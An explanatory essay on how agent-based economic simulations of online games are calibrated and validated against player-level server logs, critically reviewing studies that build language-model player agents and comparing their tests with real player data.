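# Validating agent-based economic simulations against player-level data

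## Agent-based economic models and the records they are checked against

An agent-based economic model is a computer simulation in which many separate decision-makers, called agents, earn, buy, sell and save. The program computes the price level and the degree of inequality from what the agents do, rather than taking them as inputs. Economists use these models to study housing bubbles, labour markets and pandemics, and game companies use them to test changes to in-game economies. People usually decide whether to trust a model's output by comparing it with records of what real people did. Online games supply unusually detailed records, called player-level data, because the company's servers store every purchase and trade each player makes. The counterpart in ordinary economies is microdata, which covers individual households or firms.

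Agent-based models are older than the player-level records they are checked against. In 1971 the economist Thomas Schelling put two groups of people on a grid and let them move according to who their neighbours were. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Agent-Based Modeling*, a slight preference for similar neighbours was enough to produce segregated districts. Researchers at the institute began applying the approach to economics in the late 1980s.

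### The definition

Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona (2024), in *Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models*, give a definition exact enough to show where data can enter. Take an online game with an auction house, where the studio that runs the game keeps 1% of every sale as a tax. The model has $N$ agents, with $N$ much larger than one. Agent $i$ has a state $\mathbf{x}_{i,t}$ that changes over time $t$: the player's coins, goods and level this week. The agent also has fixed attributes $\mathbf{a}_i$, perhaps a taste for trading over fighting. System-wide variables $\mathbf{y}_t$, such as the current price of iron ore, describe the game as a whole. The parameters $\boldsymbol{\theta}$ stay constant and govern everyone. The tax rate is one of them, and another might be the percentage by which sellers cut the price of goods that have not sold. Write $X_t$ for the states of all $N$ agents at time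 $t$, and $A$ for all their fixed attributes. At each step the program then draws new values like this:

$$(X_t, \mathbf{y}_t) \sim P\big(\,\cdot \mid X_0, \dots, X_{t-1};\ \mathbf{y}_0, \dots, \mathbf{y}_{t-1};\ A;\ \boldsymbol{\theta}\big)$$

The model draws each step's states and totals at random, with odds that depend on past states and totals, the agents' attributes and the parameters. Suppose ore last sold for 490 coins. An agent with a broken sword bids 500, another with a full bag accepts, and the auction completes the sale. The buyer's purse falls by 500, the seller's rises by 495, and a tax removes the other 5 coins. The latest price is now 500, and the next step starts from there. Because the draws are random, two runs from the same start can end differently, so modellers usually run the program many times.

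The formula alone fits many random processes, so Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona suggest also requiring that the agents differ from one another and that some affect others. Schelling's grid qualifies. Its state is position, its fixed attribute is race, and its parameter is a tolerance threshold. Brock and Hommes's 1998 asset-pricing model does not qualify, because it has a continuum of traders divided into only two to four types.

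Most economic theory instead uses equilibrium models, in which the economist writes down what households and firms are trying to maximise, then solves for the state in which their plans fit together, typically the prices at which demand equals supply. These models can often be solved on paper, so a reader can see why a result holds. Because the people in them re-optimise when a rule changes, they also give an answer for rules that nobody has tried. But they rely on simplifications, such as a single representative household or perfect rationality. An agent-based model can include people who follow rules of thumb and a market that takes months to settle, or never does. Its weakness is that the modeller has so much freedom that the chosen rules of behaviour can look arbitrary. Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona see data as the remedy for this.

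### An online game as an economy

In a massively multiplayer online game, thousands of people share one lasting world. They gather ore and herbs, kill monsters for loot, turn materials into weapons and potions, and trade the results. The economist Edward Castronova described Norrath, the world of the game EverQuest, as if it were a normal country, with statistics on production, labour supply, income and inflation.

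A game's money supply changes through sources and sinks. A source is a game mechanism that creates currency, such as a monster dropping coins. A sink is a mechanism that destroys currency, such as a repair fee or a tax that goes to nobody. If $M_t$ is the total number of coins in the game at time $t$, then $M_{t+1} = M_t + \text{sources} - \text{sinks}$. The server processes all these events, so the studio can in principle know every term.

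Ludgate (2011), in *The F-Words Of MMOs*, argues that prices need not climb when sources outrun sinks, as designers often fear. Ore and herbs reappear after players gather them, so the supply of goods can grow along with the supply of coins. Shops run by the computer also sell unlimited quantities at a fixed price, which caps what players can charge for the same goods, and buy unlimited quantities at another fixed price, which sets a floor. The space game EVE Online gives his argument some support. According to CCP Games' *Monthly Economic Report* (2026) for March, which publishes totals from the studio's own records, the sources of EVE's currency rose 17% in a month when all the price indices fell. The *Monthly Economic Report* (2026) for February shows the mineral index down about 52% in a year. It also shows the currency changing hands more slowly, so one month of extra coins is not conclusive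 evidence, but a model that tied prices only to the money stock would have predicted EVE's prices wrongly.

Crafting makes players depend on one another. In EVE, some players mine, some haul and some build, and there is always demand for new ships because existing ones get destroyed. Ludgate cites EverQuest II as a cautionary case. It launched in 2004 with nine crafts that needed one another's components. Almost every crafting step required a liquid that only alchemists made, and small groups ended up in effective control of a whole server's economy.

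Players sell to strangers mostly through an auction house, where buyers and sellers post prices and the game completes a sale whenever a bid meets an offer. They can also trade directly, usually without a fee, by haggling in chat and handing over the goods. Many games also sell currency or items for real money. In RuneScape, according to *An Important Message from Mod MMG* by Jagex, the game's studio, a player can buy a token called a Bond with a credit card and trade it to another player for in-game currency. Reselling that Bond requires a fee of 10% of its value, which Jagex added partly to remove currency from the game.

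### What the records contain

*No Silk Road for Online Gamers!* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2018) describes the log of Lineage, a long-running Korean game. Each line includes the time and place of an event, a code for its type (a hunt, a trade, a gain or loss of money), the character's identity, level and occupation, and the other character involved. The data covered more than 200,000 users and about six million trades over about fourteen months.

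Researchers can use records like these to compute figures that a statistical office has to estimate. USC Annenberg's *How would a massive multiplayer game respond to an economic collapse?* reports on a team that used 314 million logged transactions from EverQuest II to calculate gross domestic product and inflation. The team found that prices on one server had risen more than 50% in five months. Such records also link each player's behavior to that player's wealth. *Behavioral and Network Origins of Wealth Inequality* (2014) found that players of the online game Pardus who devoted a larger share of their actions to trade gained more wealth, while those who devoted a larger share to attacks gained less.

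For a real household the same facts lie scattered over several sources, each with its own blind spots.

| Fact | In a game log | In a real economy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Income | Every coin gained, with time and source | Tax records, often yearly; undeclared income missing |
| Spending | Every purchase, with price and seller | Household surveys: a sample of people, answering from memory or a diary |
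| Wealth | Coins and goods at any moment | Surveys and some tax records; the value of homes and possessions often a guess |
| Debt | Little or nothing, since most games have no banks | Lenders' loan records; no trace of people who do not borrow |
| Trading partner | The other character's identity | Rare for households |
| Age and sex | Absent or unverified | Present in surveys and usually in official records |

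These sources are also inconsistent with one another. Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona describe a US consumption survey that had good detail by income and age but was largely inconsistent with the national accounts, the official totals for the economy. The accounts include the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves as consumption, but the survey had no question about it. The modellers had to reconcile the two using conversion tables and their own assumptions.

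Survey answers can also be inaccurate. Newswise's *Women Outplay Men in Virtual World* reports that EverQuest II players' estimates of their own playing time differed from the server's figures enough to cast doubt on thirty years of game research based on self-reports. Server records can be inconsistent too, though on a smaller scale. CCP Games' *Monthly Economic Report* (2025) for October warns that its chart of sources and sinks disagrees with its chart of the money supply because the two use separate data.

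### What the logs lack

Game logs record only what happens inside the game. They do not include a player's wages or savings, so they can show that someone spent nothing on a cash offer but not whether that player could have afforded it. They also omit payments on the black market, where players sell game goods for real money on outside websites. The server records only one character handing a sword to another, which looks the same as a gift. Lee and colleagues estimated this trade in Lineage at about 60 million US dollars a year, roughly a quarter of the game's 2014 sales. They inferred it from trades between groups that behaved like professional suppliers and groups that behaved like ordinary players. Their weekly counts had a correlation of 0.47 with listings on two trading websites, a real but loose match, and they could not link website sellers to characters in the game.

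Lee and colleagues studied a server where the trade in game currency seemed most active. They found that 37% of the characters who traded there belonged to large star-shaped networks, in which many characters passed their earnings to a few in the centre. They identify these networks as gold farms, businesses that harvest game currency for sale, often with automated programs. The game company had banned about 66% of the characters in these networks for using such programs. If a modeller turned every trading character on that server into a simulated person, more than a third of the simulated population would represent a few businesses rather than independent players.

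Player records also tend to lack age and sex, since most games ask for little more than an email address. *Empowering Economic Simulation for Massively Multiplayer Online Games through Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) builds simulated players from the logs of a NetEase game. It mentions demographics among its records, but the main features it lists are things like hours online, money spent, rank and equipment, with no age, sex or income. China is a partial exception, because a notice from its State Administration of Press, Publication, Radio and Television requires games to register every user under a valid identity and limits minors to an hour a day on weekends and holidays. Even there, some children got round the rules with adults' identity cards or with rented or bought accounts, according to China Services Info's *Efforts sought to curb minors' online addiction*.

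An account does not always correspond to one person. In EVE, one account can hold three characters, and a person may own several accounts, which lets them work in parallel. A study of wealth in EVE, summarised in Tampere University's *The dedicated get richer*, treated accounts with the same email address as one person and ignored account sharing. Target Caller's *Players and Accounts Courtesy of CCP Quant* (2015), a player's blog post on figures from the studio, reports that about two in three players had a single account. The blogger had previously guessed roughly 1.7 accounts per player, at which 100,000 accounts would belong to some 59,000 people. A blog is weak evidence for these figures, but treating each account as a person would make a mine owner who digs with one account and sells with another look like a poor worker and a rich merchant.

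Account sharing causes the opposite mistake by combining several people in one record. Researchers can detect it from the log only by looking at how the account is played. *Automatic Player Identification in Dota 2* (2020) used mouse movements and game data to tell, with 95% accuracy, whether the same person had played two matches. *You Are Not My Teammate* (2026), on League of Legends, still has to infer a change of player from a change in style.

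### Calibration, initialisation and validation

Suppose the studio with the 1% auction tax is considering raising it to 2% and wants to know how prices would change. Jagex faced this choice in Old School RuneScape. MMO Fallout's *OSRS Begins Taxing Grand Exchange* (2021) reported that Jagex introduced a 1% tax in December 2021, with a cap of 5 million gold and an exemption for items under 100 gold. Jagex has since doubled the rate to curb inflation, according to PC Gamer's *American RuneScape players are recreating the Boston Tea Party*.

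A seller who wants to keep 1,000 coins must ask 1,010 under a 1% tax and 1,020 under a 2% tax, so if all sellers passed the tax on, prices would rise by about 1%. But the tax also removes coins from the game. On weekly sales of a billion coins, it would destroy 20 million instead of 10 million, leaving buyers with less to bid. Some players would also leave the auction and trade directly. Jagex expected this and wrote, in a post that survives as RuneScape Guides' *PJ Timer Beta & Chat Changes*, that it did not mind. The combined effect depends on how players behave, which is why the studio might want a simulation.

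Suppose a studio has logs from January to June. It first initialises the model by setting each agent's starting state and fixed traits. Until a few years ago, Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona write, economic modellers usually did this at random. Drawing each trait separately is risky even when each one matches the data, because traits are correlated. If rich players also tend to play long hours, for example, separate draws will produce too many rich players who are rarely online. Modellers of real economies therefore build synthetic populations, for example by reweighting a survey sample until its totals agree with known national totals. The studio's job is easier because it can give each agent the coins, goods and habits of one real player on 1 January.

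Calibration comes next: choosing parameter values so that the model's output matches chosen data. Some values the studio can read directly from its logs. Others, such as how quickly players give up on a dear item, it must find by trial. It runs the model with many candidate values, summarises each run in a few statistics, and keeps the values with the smallest loss, for instance

$$L(\boldsymbol{\theta}) = \sum_k w_k \left(s_k(\boldsymbol{\theta}) - d_k\right)^2$$

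where $s_k$ is a statistic from the simulation, $d_k$ the same statistic from the logs, and $w_k$ a weight that is larger for statistics known more precisely. There are many search methods and no settled ranking among them; Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona cite a comparison over 41 models in which none clearly won. They think the choice of statistics matters more than modellers usually allow. If the studio fits only the average price of ore, eager buyers with hasty sellers may fit as well as reluctant buyers with patient sellers, and those two worlds could respond quite differently to a tax. Adding the number of sales and the time that goods sit unsold would help to tell them apart.

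The studio builds and calibrates the model on the logs from January to April and keeps those from May and June as held-out data, which it uses only for testing. Validation tests whether the model is accurate enough for its purpose, using held-out data where possible. The studio runs the simulation on through May and June and compares its prices with the real ones. A model with enough adjustable parameters can reproduce almost any past it has been fitted to, so a good match in June is stronger evidence than a good match in April. How close the match must be depends on the question. If the simulated ore price is off by 5%, the studio can still use the model to rule out a 30% jump in prices, but not to detect the 1% rise calculated above. The tax also stood at 1% in all six months, so this test does not show how well the model predicts the effect of changing it.

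Modellers disagree about which comparisons matter most. Xu and colleagues focus first on the agents, building them from real records because any departure from how players behave can undermine the simulation's credibility. Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona focus on the totals, which should at least track real time series and, where possible, forecast them. Under the view known as operational validity, the tests a model must pass depend on its intended use.

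## Building simulated players from the records of real ones

Every total in a game economy is a sum over players. If the studio with the auction tax set a 2% rate, the tax would destroy coins equal to 2% of players' total auction sales. Simulated players who sell the wrong amounts will give the right number of coins destroyed only by luck. Xu and colleagues therefore build their agents from real records.

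The argument is strongest for a rule that nobody has tried, such as the 2% tax. The studio cannot check the simulated prices in advance, but it has records of how thousands of people responded to expensive ore, running out of coins and losing fights. If the simulated players respond as the real ones did, the studio has some reason to believe what they do under the new tax, and it has little other evidence. Mistakes about individuals also spread, since a simulated buyer who overpays for ore raises the price that every other agent sees next. A studio also often wants to know which players a rule affects. A tax that drives out crafters is a different problem from one that drives out speculators, even if both destroy the same number of coins.

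Xu and colleagues think that the players in older game simulations were not realistic enough. In some simulations, the modeller writes fixed rules for each agent, which tend to be too simple for a game that mixes fighting, crafting and trade. Others use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and gradually favours those that earn it a numerical reward. One example is the MMO Economist, a 2024 simulation by a team that shares several members with Xu's, which is meant to help a studio balance what players can earn by playing against what they can buy with real money. Such agents vary only through their reward formulas. To make an agent thrifty, the modeller has to choose how much more heavily its formula penalises spending.

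Xu and colleagues replace the formula with a large language model. A program sends the model a written description of a player and the player's situation, and the model outputs the next action. These agents are easy to build from records, because a modeller can turn a row of figures into a paragraph of text. They can also haggle in words, which the agents in the MMO Economist could not do.

### From 16,294 players to five descriptions

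The records cover 16,294 players of an unnamed NetEase game from 4 to 10 March 2024. Xu and colleagues list eight main features for each player: average hours online per day, money spent that week, number of in-game events joined per day, rank, character level, pieces of equipment owned, energy used, and whether the game had caught the player cheating.

They then sort the players with k-means clustering. Each player $i$ becomes a list of numbers $\mathbf{f}_i$, which is a point in a space with one dimension per feature. The algorithm starts with $k$ provisional centres, assigns every player to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its players, and repeats until the groups stop changing. It is looking for groups $C_1, \dots, C_k$ that make

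$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \sum_{i \in C_j} \lVert \mathbf{f}_i - \boldsymbol{\mu}_j \rVert^2$$

as small as it can, where $\boldsymbol{\mu}_j$ is the average of group $j$. Xu and colleagues used five groups and kept only the five centres.

GPT-4, the language model that writes the descriptions, handles raw numbers poorly, so each trait was first divided into five levels from "low" to "high". GPT-4 then turned the centre of each player group into a short profile addressed to the agent. The "Engaged Grinder" plays a lot and spends little money, the "Spending Enthusiast" does a lot of both, and the "Moderate Player" is in the middle on both. The "Steady Participant" plays a moderate amount and spends little, and the "Casual Gamer" does little of either. When a simulation starts, each agent receives one of these profiles at random, with a probability equal to that group's share of the real players.

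This procedure avoids the mistake of drawing each trait separately, because each centre combines hours and spending as an actual group of players did. But it loses many differences between individuals, since each description stands for more than 3,000 people on average and two agents with the same description start out identical. The features had already removed some differences before clustering. For example, someone who plays two hours every evening and someone who plays fourteen hours every Saturday have the same average hours per day, though the Saturday player can hardly watch the auction for a good price on other days.

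*AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that groups found in this way also depend on how researchers represent behaviour, which clustering method they use and how long they observe players. *Generative Agents for Player Decision Modeling in Games*, which predates language-model agents, distinguishes between player models that describe, predict, interpret or reproduce what players do. Someone who wants to understand groups of players need not be interested in reproducing their behaviour. Clustering is a good way to describe a population, but researchers need separate evidence that the average behaviour of 3,000 people is a good basis for simulating one person.

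The most awkward gap is trade, since none of the eight features records a purchase from another player or a sale to one. Yet the text for the Engaged Grinder says that the agent may be involved in in-game trading, which GPT-4 seems to have added as a reasonable guess about people who play a lot and pay little. The inclination to trade is probably the trait that matters most in a market simulation. A modeller with logs like Lineage's, which record every trade, could include how often each player sells, at what discount, and how long the player waits before cutting a price.

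### How an agent takes a turn

The simulated players are based on players of NetEase's game, but they act in an environment from the MMO Economist, a simplified economy in which agents walk around a map collecting material, experience and tokens, the in-game money. One unit of each raises a character's "capability", a score for its strength, by 10 points. Agents can also buy tokens with real currency, buy from a shop, or trade material at an auction. Xu and colleagues added direct trade, with a public chat for advertising goods and a private one for bargaining.

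At each turn, a program converts the state of the world into text: what the agent owns, what it has put up for sale, the current bids and offers, the resources nearby and any messages from other agents. The language model receives this text along with the profile and some memories, reasons in writing, and picks one of seven actions, such as collecting resources, bidding at the auction or negotiating. Ordinary code handles details like walking to the nearest resource. If the model picks an impossible action, such as an upgrade without materials, the program rejects it and gives the reason, so the model can choose again.

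The agent's memory has two parts. One holds the last ten turns in full. The other keeps older turns that led to success: when an action at turn $t$ earns a reward $r_t$, the program gives each of the five turns before it a score

$$s_i = r_t\,\gamma^{\,t-i}$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount factor, so turns closer to the success get more credit. The scores then fade by about 5% a turn, and the program deletes any memory whose score falls below 0.2. A memory that starts at 1 lasts about 32 turns. Every so often the model also reviews its recent actions and writes itself a new strategy.

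Xu and colleagues modelled the fading of agents' memories on psychologists' curves of human forgetting. Only each agent's profile comes from player-level data. The rewards that decide what an agent remembers come from the MMO Economist's formula for what players want. Xu and colleagues meant to avoid the reward formula, but part of it still affects agents through their memories and pulls them all, whatever their profiles, towards playing well.

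### What the tests compared

Xu and colleagues ran their tests mainly with GPT-3.5, a 2023 model that is now several generations out of date, and a current model would probably play better. But the tests differ a good deal in what they compared the simulation with, whatever model is used.

| Test | Set-up | Result | Standard of comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skill at the game | 10 agents, 200 steps, 5 runs | Capability of 121.0 where resources were plentiful; MMO Economist 92.4, random play 35.0 | Other programs |
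| Consistency with profile | 1,500 decisions per agent, rated by GPT-4 | 3.75 to 3.89 out of 5 | The profile text |
| Direct trade against auction | 30 agents, 200 steps | 6.46 tokens per unit of material in direct trade, 6.86 at auction | The expectation that direct trade is cheaper |
| Price against excess demand | 30 agents, 200 steps | Correlation of 0.67 | The law of supply and demand |
| Plentiful against scarce resources | Three levels of scarcity | More resources, more equality and less revenue | An expected trade-off |

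None of the five compares the agents with what NetEase's players did.

The skill test sets a minimum, since an agent that cannot work out how to upgrade its character cannot stand in for a player who can. Above that minimum, a higher score does not necessarily mean a more lifelike agent. If, for example, the average real player would have scored 80 in the world with plentiful resources, the MMO Economist's 92.4 would be much closer to real players than MMOAgent's 121. *RuleSmith* (2026), which uses language models as stand-in players to balance a game's rules, relies on the same kind of evidence, namely that its agents won every game against a player who picks moves at random.

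The strongest chess programs play nothing like people, so chess researchers have for years had to treat playing well and playing like a person as separate goals. Luo and colleagues describe Maia, a program that learned from twelve million online games at each level of strength to predict the move a person of that level would make, rather than the best move. A strong chess engine avoids the blunders typical of weak players. In a game economy, the equivalent mistakes would be selling too cheaply, hoarding unused items and forgetting to upgrade, all of which affect prices.

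The skill test also measures the variety of an agent's activities, which comes closer to testing whether the agent resembles a real player. Xu and colleagues say that too much variety and too little are both bad signs, and they concede that their agents fall back too often on collecting resources, the safe choice. They do not report how varied real players' activities are, which would have shown how much variety is realistic.

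The consistency test split each agent's 1,500 decisions into groups of 15, and GPT-4 rated each group from 1 to 5. A 4 means that a few decisions depart slightly from the profile, and a 3 means that some flatly contradict it. Three people rated a fifth of the groups and agreed with GPT-4 95% of the time. High agreement is less impressive if most groups deserve the same rating, because, as Luo and colleagues note, a judge who nearly always approves will look accurate when faults are rare. Rating some agents against the wrong profile would have helped. If a Casual Gamer's decisions scored 3.5 as a Spending Enthusiast, a score of 3.8 as a Casual Gamer would be very little evidence that the agent follows its profile.

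Even a perfect score would only show that an agent follows its description. If GPT-4 was wrong to describe grinders as traders, an agent that traded all day would still get full marks. The same problem affects what Xu and colleagues call role specialisation, which they present as emerging from the agents' characteristics. Agents whose profiles mentioned a reluctance to pay earned their resources through work and trade, while those whose profiles mentioned a willingness to spend bought them, so the descriptions had more or less assigned the roles.

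Two papers contain better tests. *LiveSim* (2026), a simulation of people watching live streams, uses a language model to score separately whether an agent did what the real viewer did and whether its behaviour is coherent. An agent can behave coherently without matching the real viewer. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) clusters the behaviour of real and simulated users and compares how each group is spread over the clusters. Applied to a game, this would show whether the agents' behaviour, and not just their initial descriptions, reflects the right mix of players. A simulation with 30 agents could hardly match that mix exactly, and it might include none of the rare players who spend the most.

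The market results depend on textbook economics. The auction price has a correlation of 0.67 with the gap between the number of bids and the number of offers, so the gap accounts for about 45% of the variation in price, as it should in a working market. One would expect prices to follow demand even if the agents were nothing like NetEase's players, because each agent reads the current bids, the offers and the average price before it acts, and the law of supply and demand appears many times in a language model's training text. The 6% discount in direct trade is less obvious and so more interesting. Xu and colleagues attribute it to the absence of escrow, the auction's practice of holding goods until a sale goes through. Real players might demand a discount for the risk of being cheated, or they might pay extra to get an item immediately. Logs of direct trades could show which happens in a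 particular game. The simulated price of 6.86 tokens, however, is specific to the MMO Economist's world and has no real price to match.

A bigger simulation does not solve this problem by itself. *AIvilization v0* (2026), an economy of language-model agents open to the public, produced 555,402 five-minute price records for 23 goods, with prices anchored to a ladder its designers had built in. Extreme price changes were more common than a bell curve would predict, and volatile periods tended to cluster, as in real financial markets. These patterns are good evidence that the prices are not just noise, but they appear in too many markets to show whether the agents resemble any particular group of people.

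### Training the model on the logs

The game studio Lightspeed took the comparison with real players much further. Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Playtesting*, object that both the MMO Economist and MMOAgent study mechanisms in isolation, so that a lost battle, for example, has no effect on what a player buys, and that both rely on qualitative observation for validation instead of numerical comparison with real in-game data. The second criticism is right about MMOAgent, which reports many numerical results but compares none of them with figures from the real game.

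Their own simulation covers an extraction shooter, a game in which players enter a dangerous area to collect loot and keep it only if they get out. Money enters the economy mainly as currency won in battle, and leaves it through shops run by the computer and a tax on sales between players in a "Black Market" run by the game. Agents move between four states, which are offline, online, in the market and in battle.

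MMOAgent gives its language model information about a player without retraining the model. Zhang and colleagues instead train Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, in three stages. It first learns the game's vocabulary, such as the names of weapons, from questions and answers generated by DeepSeek-V3, a larger model. It then learns from real logs to predict a player's next action, given the player's profile, earlier actions and recent results. In the last stage, reinforcement learning encourages it to reason before it chooses. Learning from logs predates language-model agents. *Dungeons & Replicants* trained simulated players on six months of actions by 213 players of the online game Aion, then had them fight increasingly difficult opponents to find out which character classes were too weak or too strong. That work dealt with combat rather than an economy.

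An agent's written reasoning makes its choices easier for a designer to follow. It is not evidence of real players' reasons, because logs record only what players did. For example, an agent's reasoning may attribute logging off to frustration after a defeat, but the logs cannot confirm that real players left for that reason.

### Predicting the next action

Zhang and colleagues tested the player model on 10,000 sequences of play from a single day. At each step the player did one of four things: went offline, fought, bought or sold. The model's accuracy is the share of steps at which it predicted the right one:

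$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{\text{number of steps predicted correctly}}{\text{number of steps}}$$

Training on the logs gave accuracy 8.34 points higher than that of DeepSeek-V3 without this training. Adding the player's profile, which summarises past play, gave another 1.85 points. This comparison with real players shows that the logs contain information about this game that a much larger general model lacked. Beating a model that was not trained on the logs is a fairly weak test, though. A simple statistical model fitted to the same logs, with no language component, would have been a stronger baseline.

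The small gain from profiles resembles a result in chess. Luo and colleagues report that Maia4All, after adapting to about 20 of a player's games, predicted that player's moves with about 53.2% accuracy, compared with about 51.4% for a version given only the player's level. The tasks are too different for the figures to be strictly comparable, but both results suggest that a player's circumstances and general type account for most of what can be predicted, and that personal history adds a little more.

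The choice of test data also matters. Luo and colleagues distinguish between testing on new moments from the same games, on new players, and on later games by the same players. A studio that wants to forecast next month needs to test on later games, and one that expects an influx of new players needs to test on new players. Zhang and colleagues do not say how they separated training from test data for the player model, and sequences from a single day cannot show how well it would predict play a month later.

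A model that predicts a player's next action more accurately can produce a worse simulation. Suppose that after each match real players fight again four times out of five and log off one time out of five. A model that always predicts "fight" is right 80% of the time. A model that picks "fight" with a probability of 80% and "log off" with a probability of 20% is right only $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of the time. But the second model produces sessions of the right length, about five matches on average, whereas players simulated by the first would never log off and would keep adding coins to the game's money supply. This problem could affect Zhang and colleagues' test, because they report that their four actions were unevenly distributed, with far fewer steps offline than in battle.

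*UserArena* (2026), a benchmark for simulated online shoppers, tests the two abilities separately. In replay, the simulator predicts the next action at each step of a real session from the recorded situation. After a wrong prediction, the next step still starts from what the real shopper did, so mistakes don't build up. In rollout, the simulator generates every action until the session ends, and the benchmark compares whole sessions and their totals with real ones. It also makes the comparison separately for groups of users, sorted by how active they are, how readily they buy and how many categories they browse. The accuracy figures of Zhang and colleagues come from replay. They ran hundreds of agents over simulated weeks, and their control panel displays the distribution of wealth and the consumption of resources, so they had the data for a rollout test too. However, they report no comparison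 of the simulated price level or money supply with the game's own.

### Learning from one season and testing on the next

The best-designed test in the Lightspeed work is of the separate model that determines whether an agent wins a match and how much it earns. Zhang and colleagues trained this model on the first season of 2025, using players who had fought between 35 and 40 matches. They sorted the players into five groups by clustering more than a dozen features, including playing time, reputation and average kills. They then compared the model's predictions for each group with the results from the second season, which they had kept out of the training data.

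For each group they plotted average income and win rate match by match, next to the real figures. The predictions were closest for players who were accumulating wealth quickly and those developing steadily, and noticeably worse for novices and casual players. Those last two groups may well be the most likely to give up after a bad match, and a designer would especially want to know about them. The study also included only players with similar numbers of matches, which left out people who quit after five matches and people who played hundreds.

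According to the captions, the curves align "with a fixed shift", so the simulated curve has about the right shape but sits a constant distance above or below the real one. That may be harmless if a designer only wants to know whether novices' earnings rise with experience, but it is a serious problem for the money supply. If each match pays $c$ coins too much, then $N$ players who each fight $m$ matches receive $N \times m \times c$ excess coins. With 10,000 players, 35 matches each and an excess of 100 coins per match, that is 35 million coins. The error goes the same way for everyone, so adding more agents does not reduce it. Zhang and colleagues do not explain in the text how large the shift is or where it comes from. A modeller could measure it in the first weeks of a new season and correct for it, but those weeks would then be calibration data, and only the rest of the season could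 serve as a test.

### The trading platform

Zhang and colleagues also simulated a rule change that had already happened in the real game. At first the game had no official way to exchange items, so players traded informally by handing things over during play. This depended on trust, and some players got cheated. The developer later opened the Black Market, where players could trade safely and pay a tax. In the simulation, opening the Black Market reduced the share of informal trading from 27.4% to 1.5%. Zhang and colleagues say the agents who kept trading informally did so mainly from habit, and conclude that the system "can faithfully reproduce real-world causal effects".

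Both percentages come from the simulation. Zhang and colleagues compare simulated players before and after the change, and give no figure for informal trading in the real game at either time. A fall is believable, because a language model given a safer way to trade will usually use it, and so will most people. But a studio would need to know the size of the fall, and there are reasons to expect a smaller one in reality. As with Jagex's auction tax, some players would trade directly to avoid paying, and friends who trust one another would lose little by doing so. If 10% of real trades had stayed informal, the simulation would have left out most of the untaxed trade.

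Zhang and colleagues do not say whether the logs they used to train the agents came from before or after the Black Market opened. If they came from after, the model had already learned from people who used the market, and the test would partly measure what the model had memorised. Training only on logs from before the opening and comparing the simulated fall with the real one afterwards would make this a much stronger test.

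In September 2026, Luo and colleagues still used this system as their example of simulating players' behaviour from logs, adding that such systems need held-out comparisons with the specific behaviours or responses they simulate. Such comparisons exist for other aspects of play and for online shopping. *MeepleLM* (2026) simulates board-game players' opinions and checks how many of the views in real reviews appear in its simulated ones. Łajewska (2026), in *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation*, builds profiles of Amazon users from months of their activity and uses them to predict the results of A/B tests, experiments in which a company shows two versions of something to different groups of users. Each prediction can then be checked against an experimental result.

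A game studio cannot easily run such an experiment on a trading platform. Zhang and colleagues say that small A/B tests are no use for major changes like this one. A market open to only a few hundred players would have few sellers and erratic prices. But Lightspeed's game has already opened its market to everyone. If its logs recorded the items that players handed over before and after the opening, 27.4% and 1.5% can be compared with the real figures.

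## Fitting and forecasting the aggregates

Even if Lightspeed's simulated players matched every action in the logs, a designer would not know the rules real players follow, because logs do not record reasons. A player who lists ore at 480 coins while everyone else asks 500 may need money for a repair or expect the price to fall, and would probably react differently to a higher auction tax in each case. More months of logs would rule out some possible rules but would not identify the right one.

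Economists have had this problem for decades because, unlike perfect rationality, imperfect rationality can take any number of forms. Poledna, Miess and colleagues (2023), in *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model*, call it the "wilderness of bounded rationality", a name borrowed from the economist Christopher Sims. If modellers can choose any rules of thumb for buyers and sellers, some combination will fit almost any historical data.

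The second view of validation avoids this problem by testing models against things people can observe. The studio may never know why its players sell, but at the end of June it will know the exact June price of ore, so it can check a forecast made in May. If a model keeps forecasting the price well, and does better than simpler methods, the studio has a reason to trust it that does not depend on anyone's opinion of its rules. Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona point out that agent-based modellers are often proud of their reasonable assumptions, but ask who decides which ones are reasonable. They would rather test whether an assumption improves the forecasts and drop complicated ones that do not.

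The view also suits what studios often want to know. A designer worried about inflation needs the price level to be right, and individual errors tend to cancel out in it if they are independent.

### From broad patterns to actual time series

Until about ten years ago, modellers tested most agent-based models of whole economies only by checking whether they reproduced stylised facts, which are broad regularities found in many countries and periods, such as a few very large firms alongside many small ones. They compared the average or the volatility of a simulated series with the real one, but did not check whether the simulated economy slumped in the same years as the real one. Platt (2019), in *A Comparison of Economic Agent-Based Model Calibration Methods*, argues that this makes it impossible to compare models properly, because very many models with different rules of behaviour reproduce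 similar sets of facts.

Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona classify models by whether they take only model-wide values from data, such as a tax rate, or also the states and traits of individual agents. They also distinguish models meant to match summary statistics from those meant to track actual time series, quarter by quarter. They call a model data-driven if it takes at least one trait or state from data for every agent, or if it tracks at least one real series. Most of the older models did neither. A 2019 model by Papadopoulos tracks real series without starting its agents from data, while a 2017 model by Otto and colleagues only starts its agents from data. The model by Poledna and colleagues does both, so it falls in the most data-driven group.

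MMOAgent counts as data-driven under this definition because every agent's profile comes from NetEase's records, even though the simulation doesn't track any series from the real game. The classification is based on how a model uses data, and a model in the top group can still forecast badly.

In 1974, before such models were called agent-based, Barbara Bergmann built one with workers, firms, a bank, a government and a central bank, and fitted it to American statistics from 1967 to 1970. According to Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona, the agent-based macroeconomics that developed some thirty years later produced important theoretical results but had little connection to real data until recently.

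To track a series, a model must also be in the right state at the right time. A model can produce recessions as often as the real economy does and still put them in the wrong years. To time the 2008 crisis correctly, a modeller would need to know how far imbalances had built up in the financial system, which nobody observed directly. Estimating such hidden quantities as the simulation runs is called data assimilation. In one common method, the ensemble Kalman filter, the modeller runs many copies of the model, compares them with each new observation, and shifts their hidden values towards those that would have produced that observation. A studio has much less to estimate, because at the start of any week it can reset every simulated purse and inventory to the real one, leaving only things like players' expectations hidden.

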